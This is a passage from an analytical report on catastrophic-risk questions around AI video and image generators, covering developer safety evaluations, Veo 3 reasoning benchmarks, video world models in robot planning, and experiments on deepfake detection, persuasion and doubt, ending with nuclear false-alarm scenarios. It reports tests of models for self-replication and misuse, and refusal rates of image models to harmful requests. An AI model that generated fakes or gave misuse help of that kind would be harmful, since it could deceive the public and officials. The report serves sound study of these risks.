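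This doesn't prove that Google skipped such tests. The company often relies on results from a related language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) cites an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying model, which had reached none of the critical levels. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, and inferred that the image model was also unlikely to reach any of them.

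The inference is reasonable with respect to knowledge, because an image model will rarely have more knowledge than the strongest language model in its family. But it holds only if drawing the information adds nothing, which OpenAI's bioweapons expert questioned. Google didn't publish the inference for Omni Flash.

*Veo*, Google's technical report on its video generator Veo 3, describes direct tests of the model for self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity. Among other things, the testers asked whether Veo 3 could make tutorials on basic hacking skills, produce viral videos to raise money for itself, or generate training data for harmful robots. They found little evidence of danger. Veo 3 was bad at writing text and made small visual mistakes that showed its videos were generated. It also tended to add dramatic camera angles and cuts, which spoiled any attempt to imitate rough, coercive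 footage.

The report also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and missiles. Google judged that Veo 3 understood the relevant physics too poorly to give meaningful help to anyone trying to cause harm. Google was right to test this rather than assume it, and the result is stronger evidence than OpenAI's argument from Sora's design.

Unusually, the same tests covered fake footage of attacks that could circulate as real and cause panic. Google counted the model's errors in depicting missile launches, interceptions and explosions as reassuring. They are less reassuring than errors in a technical diagram, which would stop a weapon built from it from working, because a frightened viewer who has never seen a missile interception may well believe inaccurate footage of one.

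Several of these reassurances also depend on flaws that developers are trying to fix. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for its safety evaluation and reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1. This is sensible for a small update, but after enough small updates, the published evidence describes a model that hardly anyone uses.

Zhu and colleagues tested Chinese and American image generators for misuse in general, with no separate biological threshold. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused 0.45% of the harmful requests and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite refused 2.54%, compared with 5.38% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the most cautious of the 11. The Wan model, which refused least, also produced the least usable pictures, scoring 3.46 out of 5 against 4.20 for GPT Image 2. That is somewhat reassuring for now, but AI judges gave these scores based on what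 was visible in the image, and a bioweapons expert might rank the models quite differently.

### Veo 3 as a general problem-solver

The case that video models lead toward general AI rests on a different kind of test. The best-known example, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), tested whether Veo 3 could solve visual problems it had not been trained to solve, which is what "zero-shot" means. Some years ago, one language model that people could prompt replaced many specialised programs for translation, summarising and other tasks. The researchers thought the same might now happen in computer vision.

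The researchers gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. They analysed 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks they made 12 attempts each and judged success themselves, and for seven more they measured performance systematically. The table gives some of the measurements from those seven tasks. All are based on the best of ten attempts except the last, which is based on a single attempt.

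| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Get through a 5×5 maze without crossing a wall | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Line up all the animals in a picture, with none missing or added | Up to 93% | About chance for Veo 2 |
| Trace the edges of objects (score out of 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialised software |
| Separate the objects in a picture (score out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image model Nano Banana |
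| Complete a visual analogy that involves rotation or reflection | Below chance | Below chance for Veo 2 |

Google had announced Veo 2 only about half a year before Veo 3, so the progress on mazes was fast. The 78% needs some care, however, because it counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, then

$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.78$$

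which gives $p \approx 0.14$, or about one success in seven tries. The true average would be higher if some mazes were much easier than others. Either way, a system that needs several tries at a small maze is some distance from reliable planning.

The video model also may not have solved every task itself. Wiedemer and colleagues used Veo through a service in which a language model first rewrites each prompt, and they acknowledge that this language model probably solved some tasks, such as the sudokus. To check, they gave several key problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro as pictures and found that it couldn't solve them reliably on its own. But Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when they gave it the mazes as text, so Veo's advantage came partly from processing images better.

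Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best wording beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random ones. The researchers take this to mean that their results understate what the model can do. That is fair, but rephrasing the question would affect a person who understood symmetry much less.

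The paper concludes by predicting that video models will become general-purpose tools for machine vision, which is a more modest claim than its title suggests. A system could fulfill that prediction and still be unable to write a contract or run a company.

### What later tests found

Wiedemer and colleagues suggested that a video model reasons frame by frame, as a language model reasons word by word, and called this a "chain of frames". *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this. Its experiments with diffusion models indicate that the reasoning happens mostly across the steps that remove noise. On this view, a model solving a maze drafts the whole video at once, including the end of the route, and then refines it.

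To test whether a model changes its solution as the picture sharpens, *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) recorded the solution visible inside four open models at successive stages of noise removal. The models corrected a wrong solution in fewer than 1% of cases at any stage. Between steps 10 and 20, they replaced one wrong solution with another about 25% of the time and never switched to a right one. In the second half of the process, more than 90% of solutions didn't change.

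He and colleagues also tested leading video models on 27 kinds of realistic task, such as packing a bag or driving a toy car through a maze. They multiplied a score for finishing the task by a score for following the rules, so a car that reached the goal by driving through a wall would lose marks. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 did best, with 51.0 out of 100, while Sora 2 got 36.7 and Google's Veo 3.1 got 32.0. MiniMax-H3, which the researchers list as open source, came second with 44.4. Because people can run an open-source model themselves, the controls on hosted services wouldn't contain this kind of reasoning if it ever became dangerous.

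The researchers kept only tasks that at least one current model could solve and at least one couldn't, so the scores don't measure general intelligence. The failures are more informative than the scores. In one video, a laptop tilts but the cup on its lid stays put, and in another, a second car appears halfway through a maze. The models often failed to show the solution even when the researchers wrote it out in full in the prompt, so they had trouble carrying out an answer as well as working one out.

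*ViGoR-Bench* (2026) calls a similar pattern an "illusion of reasoning". On that benchmark, the older Kling 1.6 scored 77% for the visual quality of its working but reached the right result only 1.6% of the time. Judging these systems by a few impressive clips is therefore likely to overrate them.

Training can raise the scores. In *OpenCoF*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on reasoning videos from 11 families of task and reported considerable gains on four benchmarks. A study by He and colleagues examined another version of the same base model, which other researchers had trained on a million artificial examples. Its score rose by 40.5 points on tasks that closely resembled the training examples but by only 6.2 on tasks that didn't. The model seems to have improved at particular puzzles more than in general ability, although early language models were also narrow before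 they improved.

### World models, robots and the question of goals

One objection to treating video generators as a step toward dangerous AI is that they have no goals and take no actions beyond producing a clip. Most accounts of how general AI could cause a catastrophe involve a system that pursues a goal over time.

The usual reply is that a video generator can serve as the planning part of a system that does have a goal. A world model is a program that predicts what will happen next, given the present situation and an action. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for a possible series of actions, $f(s,a)$ for the predicted outcome, and $R$ for a score of how well that outcome meets the goal. A planner then chooses

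$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} R\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

which means the actions whose predicted outcome scores highest. A video generator can supply $f$, the prediction. The goal $R$ and the search through possible actions come from other software and from the people who set it up. The objection is therefore correct about the generator alone, and the reply is correct about the whole system. A better $f$ makes the system better at reaching any goal, including a harmful one.

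Robotics researchers already build systems of this kind. *Action Images* (2026) explains that many of them first generate a video of what the robot should see next and then work out which movements would produce it. Newer systems generate the video and the movements together. One of these, DreamZero, described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), can handle tasks outside its training and transfer its skills between different robot bodies. *Action Images* represents a robot arm's movements as pictures, so that the video model itself acts as the controller. Because these pictures are the robot's instructions, the video generator can be said to take actions, although a person still gives it its goal.

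A planner can also make up for some of the weaknesses that He and colleagues found, such as a generator's failure to correct itself, by using more than one attempt. A system could generate ten possible futures, have a separate program reject those that break the rules, and act on the best of the rest. Wiedemer and colleagues found that performance kept rising up to ten attempts, with no sign of levelling off. This works only if the checker is good and the right answer is among the ten. If a model always predicts that cups will stay put on a tilted laptop, for example, all ten of its plans for clearing a desk could contain the same error.

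Some developers take the robotics use seriously enough to keep funding it. When OpenAI announced the end of Sora, it told Axios that the research team would continue to work on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). The company was short of computing power and wanted to focus on fewer things, so keeping this research suggests that it still expected something from it. But it gave up the video product to free resources for other work, which suggests that it didn't see video as its quickest way forward.

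Video models could contribute to catastrophe by advancing general AI, but the route is indirect. A good world model would mostly improve a machine's physical skill. The abilities that companies already treat as potentially catastrophic, such as finding security flaws or helping someone design a weapon, depend mainly on language and code, and the models that have these abilities gained them without generating video. Physical skill would matter more if a dangerous AI system needed robots to replace human help, but a robot that can pack a bag is still far from being able to run a power station. The evidence for this route would be stronger if an agent that plans with a video model clearly beat an otherwise identical agent on long and unfamiliar tasks in an experiment.

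Tests of a generator on its own will miss this kind of risk. OpenAI argues correctly that an image model can't execute code, but an agent that uses one as a tool may be able to. Developers therefore need to test the assembled system as well as its parts. Google took a small step in that direction when it asked whether Veo 3 could produce training data for harmful robots.

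## Experiments on detection, belief and persuasion

Two of the routes to catastrophe depend on how people react to what a model produces. A sudden crisis requires somebody to believe a fake, and a slow loss of accountability requires people to stop believing true recordings. The second reaction is a step in Rini's argument that experiments can partly check. Researchers have studied how fakes affect people much less than whether people can spot them. For *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), Ching, Twomey and colleagues searched for experiments on how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and kept 22 of the 2,004 papers they started with.

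### Telling real from fake

The broadest summary of the older research is *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. People were right 55.5% of the time on average, but the range of plausible values (49% to 62%) includes the 50% expected from guessing. They did slightly better on video (57.3%) than on still images (53.2%). In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still faces and found 56.1% accuracy, which they counted as better than chance, though accuracy that low is still not much use in practice.

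Some older fakes were much easier to spot. *Is this real?* lists video studies with average accuracy from 58% to 89%. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants recognised 83% of fake presidential speeches voiced by an actor, but only 72% of those with a computer-generated voice. Knowing how a president looks and talks helps viewers a good deal, and they don't have that advantage when the video is a stranger's footage of a fire.

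The best test of current video generators is *Sure Enough to Share?* by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025 they showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants correctly identified clips as real or generated 62.5% of the time.

Accuracy alone can mislead, because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake. Xue and colleagues therefore also calculated a measure of skill that allows for such habits:

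$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of AI videos that a viewer calls AI, $F$ is the share of real videos wrongly called AI, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who calls every video AI has equal values of $H$ and $F$ and scores zero. Participants had some skill, but not much. Their average score was 0.66, which corresponds to about 63% accuracy for a viewer equally inclined to answer "AI" or "real".

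That skill would be less useful outside the laboratory, where fakes may be less common. Suppose one in ten clips in a person's feed is fake, and the person correctly identifies 62.5% of the fake clips and 62.5% of the real ones. Out of 1,000 clips, they would catch about 63 of the 100 fakes and wrongly reject about 338 of the 900 real ones, so more than four-fifths of the clips they called fake would be real. People who try hard to spot fakes by eye could therefore end up doubting a lot of real footage, even if no politician encourages them to.

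Participants predicted their own scores quite well on average, but they overestimated their rank among others by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident about individual clips were also more willing to share them and more inclined to call them human-made. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who share clips may be worse than average at knowing when to doubt their own judgment.

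In a smaller experiment, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. Viewers recognised 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had made from a text prompt as AI-generated, compared with 79% of the AI clips that began as a still picture. They correctly judged 64% of the real footage to be real. Each method supplied only six AI clips, and designers had picked the best of several attempts, so the 43% may not apply to Veo 3 clips in general.

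On average, viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues leaned slightly toward trusting the clips, calling about 54% of them real, although the researchers report a general bias toward assuming that videos are synthetic. Viewers were suspicious mostly of nature footage, where they correctly identified only 48% of the real clips.

Studies of still images disagree even more. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) showed 165 users images from a set of 120 difficult ones, and they correctly classified an average of 54%. The artificial images were made with Midjourney. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that people recognised 80% of portraits from ChatGPT-4o and 89% of those from Google's Imagen 3 as AI-generated. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the gap. Studies that use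 hard cases are the better guide to deliberate deception, because a forger can generate fifty versions and post the best one.

Training helps somewhat. In experiments that tried to improve people's performance, scores reached about 65% in *As good as chance* and 62% for the faces that Stockner and colleagues studied. People may also do better together. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) looks at a Reddit forum whose members work together to decide whether a picture or clip is real. Most experiments rule this out because each participant judges alone.

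### Whether video persuades more than text

A person can believe that a video is real without being persuaded by it. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues measured belief and persuasion separately in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), which reports experiments with 7,609 Americans. They used 72 real clips, mostly political advertisements and popular videos about COVID-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned participants to watch it, read a detailed transcript, or see nothing.

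Compared with text, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 to 0.28 standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's answers vary, but moved opinions on the issue by only 0.08 to 0.11. If answers follow a bell curve, the typical viewer was more convinced that the event had happened than about 60% of readers were, and agreed with the message more than about 53% of them did. The largest effect any clip had on opinions was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief.

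Because these clips were genuine, the result is more useful for judging future fakes. A perfect deepfake would look exactly like a real video, and real videos were only slightly more persuasive than their own transcripts. Better realism alone therefore can't make political video vastly more persuasive. But a forger, unlike a campaign, can show something that never happened.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested whether people believed invented events. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they surveyed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Some participants scrolled through a news feed containing a fabricated scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run in that year's Democratic presidential primary. The fake deceived 42% of those who saw it as video,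 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video did not damage feelings about Warren significantly more than an ordinary attack advertisement did.

The same researchers then asked participants to pick out deepfakes among eight news clips. Only 21% identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Lucas concludes that a deepfake becomes less believable as its content becomes more controversial, which limits its power to cause a scandal. This seems right for familiar politicians in ordinary times, but it is less reassuring for periods of high tension, when people already expect shocking news.

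Other experiments have found a bigger advantage for video. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 participants fabricated scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice. The fake videos substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not. Dan used several stories, so the result depends less on one politician than the Warren experiment's does.

An Irish experiment with more mixed results, by Gillian Murphy and colleagues, asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with public tools, then tested them on 443 people. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an amateur audio or video fake and 25% after a video made with a paid service. The paid-service video cut willingness to vote for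 one politician, Simon Harris, by 23%, but the audio version cut it by 31%. Fakes of a second politician, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

Nearly all these fakes came from older tools, and their flaws probably made them less effective. In 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues gave 365 Americans a seven-minute video lesson about viruses (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). Some saw the original presenter, and others saw versions with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Visible and audible flaws made the lesson less credible, although people learned about as much from it. If the Warren experiment were repeated with a current generator, the fake videos would probably deceive more people. It is doubtful that they would also change more opinions, given how little real video changed them.

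For catastrophic risk, whether a fake makes people believe an event has happened matters more than whether it changes their opinions about policy, because a fake order or a fake attack has its effect through that belief. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had its clearest advantage in convincing people that an event had happened.

### Pictures compared with conversation

Unlike a fixed message, a chatbot can answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared the two on British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a percentage scale before and after talking to a chatbot, while others read a 200-word argument by the same model. Conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than its written message, a difference of 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%, or 3.6 points. These figures imply that the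 written messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Video's advantage over text may be close to dialogue's advantage over a written message. Assuming that opinions on a percentage scale have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the advantage of video that Wittenberg and colleagues found would be worth 2.4 to 3.3 points. The largest part of the chatbot's effect came from the argument itself, which had moved people by 7 points before any conversation.

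The comparison is rough because the experiments used different issues, countries and texts. A better one would give the same argument to four groups, one through text, one through video, one through a text chat and one through a live conversation with a generated face. The live conversation deserves attention because it would combine the believability of video with the ability to answer back, as fraudsters do on fake video calls.

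*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts, including professional political canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. But those participants had agreed to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which two months of covert persuasion had very little effect. An effect that looks large right after one conversation may not accumulate in ordinary life, and the same may be true of fake video.

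### Fakes that people know are fake

Many laws and platform rules rely on labels, so it matters whether a fake still influences people who know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, Americans watched what seemed to be secret footage of a local official admitting he had taken a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a vegan influencer confess she had been seen eating meat. Both characters were fictional, and each video had a real version with an actor and a deepfake version with the same script.

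Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, even when it was the real version. The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and based that judgment on the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Told that this video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
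| Fake bribery confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real bribery confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake vegan confession | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real vegan confession | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

About half of the people told that the video was fake still relied on it. For comparison, about 10% judged the official guilty when noise covered the incriminating words. Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this result. Among participants in the third experiment who accepted that the video was fake, half still used it as evidence of guilt.

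Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation. The official didn't exist, so participants may have treated the question as one about a story, just as a film viewer will say a character is guilty while knowing that an actor played him. The fake confession was also nearly the only evidence participants had, whereas a juror or voter would usually have more.

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave participants more context. They told 1,250 people in Britain about a hit-and-run, with statements from a witness, the victim's family and a local politician. Most participants then watched a deepfake in which a woman named that politician as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake considerably lowered their belief in his guilt, but they still thought he was guiltier than people who hadn't seen the video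 did. This case was also fictional, but the result makes it seem less likely that deepfakes influenced people only because of one unusual script.

In 2021, Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands altered speeches by real politicians rather than fictional ones. In one, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches, yet still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Dan, by contrast, found that journalists' fact-checks did reduce the damage.

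The harm to Pelosi and her Dutch counterpart had mostly faded within a week, and the fake speeches didn't change participants' wider political beliefs. That recovery would help a politician who could wait a month, but not if people had already acted on the fake.

### Doubt about true recordings

In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published the best-known experiment on doubt. They showed a representative sample of 2,005 people versions of a BuzzFeed video in which a fake Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the video reveals the trick. Two groups saw shortened versions without the reveal, and a third saw the whole video. As Good Authority explains, the shortened versions were no more likely than the full one to convince people that Obama had said the words, but they left many more people unsure. Those who were unsure had less trust in news on social media.

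Vaccari and Chadwick's evidence that the deceptive clips caused uncertainty is stronger than their evidence that uncertainty lowered trust in the news. They randomly assigned which version people saw, but they couldn't randomly assign uncertainty itself, and people who are easily confused by a clip may have trusted the news less for other reasons. Lower trust in social media isn't always bad, but it becomes harmful when people also stop believing reliable reports.

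Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend more directly in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, reported in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, who then called it fake or responded in some other way. According to Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, politicians who falsely called the scandal fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and this worked on voters of different parties. It was less successful when the evidence was a video. In a further experiment, fact-checking removed the benefit.

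The difference between text and video fits Fallis's account of information quite well. Everybody knows that anyone can type a false story, so a denial is plausible. When these experiments took place, most people presumably thought a convincing fake video was hard to make. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024), Schiff and colleagues wrote that claims of deepfakes were "currently less believable" than attacks on written reports, but that was before Sora 2 and Veo 3. Repeating the experiment with the same scandals would be one of the clearest available tests of whether video is losing its value as evidence. If doubt about video is growing, the gap between text and video should shrink.

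False labels can also discredit genuine footage. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, telling viewers that the real bribery confession was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 90% to 66%. The same false label had little effect on the real vegan video, where most viewers seem not to have believed it. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It’s Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that accusations of misinformation or disinformation made an authentic political speech less credible for at least three days, but didn't change people's views on the policy it discussed. The more extreme accusations were less believable than the mild ones, so someone trying to discredit real footage may do better by expressing doubt than by alleging a plot.

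Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings about deepfakes because they spread cynicism. Their own figures allow a rough check. The general warning stopped 24.0 in every 100 viewers from relying on the fake confession, and 7.6 in every 100 from relying on the real one. If a share $p$ of such videos is fake and both mistakes are equally bad, the warning does more good than harm only when

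$$24.0\,p > 7.6\,(1-p)$$

which means when more than about 24% of the videos are fake. The groups had only about 40 people each, so the true threshold could be quite different. Still, the advice looks sensible for ordinary news and wrong for a channel where fakes are common.

Partisanship also affects what people doubt. When Barari and colleagues showed a real clip of Obama hinting at a post-election deal to Russia's president, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic. For a real clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19, the figures were 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. The two parties differed more over authentic videos than over deepfakes. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that prior loyalties strongly influence what people believe. It also shows that a genuine video could fail to settle a political argument as early as 2020.

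### From volunteers to people in a crisis

Most of these participants were paid volunteers who saw one or two fakes, alone, and answered questions within minutes. They couldn't ask a friend or check another news site, which probably makes fakes look more powerful than they are, at least for claims that people have time to check. Other features make fakes look less powerful. Real campaigns can repeat a message for months, and in the American half of Hameleers and colleagues' experiment a second viewing increased the damage to Pelosi. Participants also have to look at whatever they are shown, whereas people scrolling through a feed do not. MIT News records that David Rand, who worked on the comparison of video and text, told Gizmodo that video may catch more people's attention in a feed and so reach a wider audience.

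Averages are also a poor guide to panic because they can hide large effects on a few people. Suppose a fake has no effect on 999 of every 1,000 viewers but moves the last one by 80 points on a 100-point scale, enough to make that person act. The average moves by 0.08 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment would need more than two million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that shift. If ten million people saw the fake, 10,000 of them would act, which could matter a great deal if they were all customers of one bank.

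Generals and heads of government resemble the average volunteer even less. They have advisers, sensors and direct lines to other officials, which should make a fake easier to expose, but they also have less time and much more to lose by waiting. Experiments can't fully reproduce that pressure, because no ethics committee would let researchers convince participants that missiles were on the way.

Some researchers have started to test people in the relevant professions. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training made analysts better at separating real photographs from AI-generated ones. The study used 47 real images and 50 artificial ones. A more informative exercise would put a fake among genuine reports during a simulated emergency and record how long the analysts took to reject it and what they recommended in the meantime.

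## Scenarios of nuclear alarm, war and financial panic

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes one of the clearest arguments that a fake could help start a nuclear war. Her essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025) appeared in Foreign Affairs, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. American and Russian forces can launch as soon as their sensors report incoming missiles, so a leader may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real.
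2. An American president needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike. A land-based missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can call it back.
3. Officials who check a warning use open sources as well as secret ones. They look at satellite data, but also at foreign leaders' statements, social media and foreign news.
4. A deepfake in those open sources could make a harmless event look like an attack. Her examples are a Russian missile test and a Chinese live-fire exercise.
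5. AI software that interprets sensor data could also report an attack that isn't happening, and staff may defer to it.

Software that misreads sensor data is a different danger from a fake video and needs a different remedy. Dumbacher wants governments to keep AI out of early warning altogether. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives three reasons to expect that governments won't let AI make the launch decision: rivals could manipulate its inputs, there is no data on nuclear wars to train it on, and American law is an obstacle.

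None of that would stop a president from seeing a deepfake on a phone. To address this, Dumbacher suggests that intelligence agencies label machine-made material and that advisers learn to distrust anything they can't verify. She also suggests giving intelligence staff guaranteed time to validate the evidence. She thinks accuracy should come before speed, because the United States could still retaliate after absorbing a first strike.

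### From a sensor to a decision

American nuclear warning begins with satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and radars that track the missile in flight. The two rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many other military networks feed into these systems or could do so. These connections give officers more ways to check an alarm, but false information can also enter through them.

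| Step | How a fake could enter | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: satellites or radars report a launch | Only if an intruder put false data into the warning system itself | Closed networks and physical separation from the internet |
| Cross-check: officers look for confirmation | Online footage of launches or explosions seems to confirm a sensor fault | A second type of sensor that detects nothing; calls to the supposed targets |
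| Briefing: staff decide what to pass upwards | Somebody includes a fake clip, or a cloned voice reaches an official directly | Labels on unverified material; calling back on a known line |
| Decision: the leader chooses a response | The leader has already seen the clip and believes it | Advisers who contradict it; the option to wait |

A video posted online can't put a missile track on a radar screen, so a fake alone is very unlikely to trigger a launch on warning. A fake could do more harm by making a real sensor fault look like an attack. It could also help start a conventional war, which leaders can begin without seeing a missile track, and that war might later turn nuclear.

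Comparing several open sources may not expose a careful forger. *On the Horizon* (2022) describes "compositional deepfakes", which are sets of fakes that together support one false story. A hostile government could release a fake video of a missile launch, along with a matching satellite picture and a minister's statement. An analyst who compared them would find that they agreed, although radar would show no launch.

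### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

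The training scenario was a more convincing fake than any video could be, because it gave experts the data they would expect in a real attack, on equipment they trusted. Independent sensors still showed that there was no attack. This is good evidence against the idea that a false alarm based on a convincing picture could lead to a launch.

The Soviet alarm of September 26, 1983 is more worrying. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a satellite system to report five missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to judge the warning before ground radars could have detected any missiles. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Dumbacher writes that Soviet leaders would have had reason to retaliate if he had reported a real attack. But they would probably have had radar data to check first,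 so Petrov was not the only safeguard.

Petrov's judgement depended on how likely he thought an attack was before the alarm, and a fake could change that estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer puts the chance of an attack in the next hour at one in a million, and that the alarm is 10,000 times as likely to sound if there is an attack as if there isn't. After the alarm, the officer should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. If a crisis and a stream of convincing footage had already raised the first estimate to one in a thousand, the same alarm should raise it to about 91%. An officer who knew that most such footage was fake should barely change the first estimate because of it, which is a good reason to train warning staff to ignore the footage.

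### War games and written scenarios

Few published exercises seem to have tested synthetic media on people who plan or fight wars, although armed forces keep many of their war games secret. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* describes one exception, a NATO experiment set in what it calls a realistic warfighting scenario. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, designed the deepfakes. Experienced war planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but they also faced deepfakes and hostile AI analysis tools. Reality Defender concluded that deepfakes can affect decisions even when verified reports contradict them.

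A detection company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. "Affect" could also cover anything from asking for another report to recommending a strike. The planners faced two kinds of bad information at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the video. A comparison group that received the same false claims in writing would help show how much risk the video adds.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, reports a much larger war game about cyberattacks on nuclear systems. The game had 580 players and tested whether uncertainty about technology leads them to attack first or to hold back. Fear that their own systems were vulnerable gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons, and overconfidence in their own cyber weapons looked more dangerous. This is mildly reassuring about confusion in general, but a player who doubts a computer network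 is in a different position from one who has just seen video of a city burning.

Most of the other work consists of written scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) includes one crisis between the United States and North Korea and another involving India, Pakistan and a non-state group. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, has written three more, in which AI shapes leaders' perceptions, contaminates intelligence and confuses the signals that nuclear powers send each other. In passages reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026), he argues that synthetic content can influence the earliest assessments of a crisis, before anyone has checked the content. Such scenarios can help find weak points in a procedure, but they can't establish how likely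 a disaster is, because the writer decides how easily each official is deceived.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists pairs Lin's scenarios with a real case from October 2022, when Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues there that Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation, risking a war between Russia and NATO. But at least one of the photographs Russian officials published was an old picture from Slovenia's radioactive waste agency, so AI was hardly essential to the campaign.

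### A coup, a false surrender and a market dip

*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, says the disputed video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, "sparked" a coup, which is probably too strong. The video showed Bongo's New Year address. On January 7, 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station, but loyal forces defeated them within hours. Their leader said the address had strengthened doubts about whether Bongo was fit to govern, a complaint that made sense even if the video was real. The rumour of a deepfake only added to existing suspicion about his health. Bongo stayed in power until a different coup in 2023.

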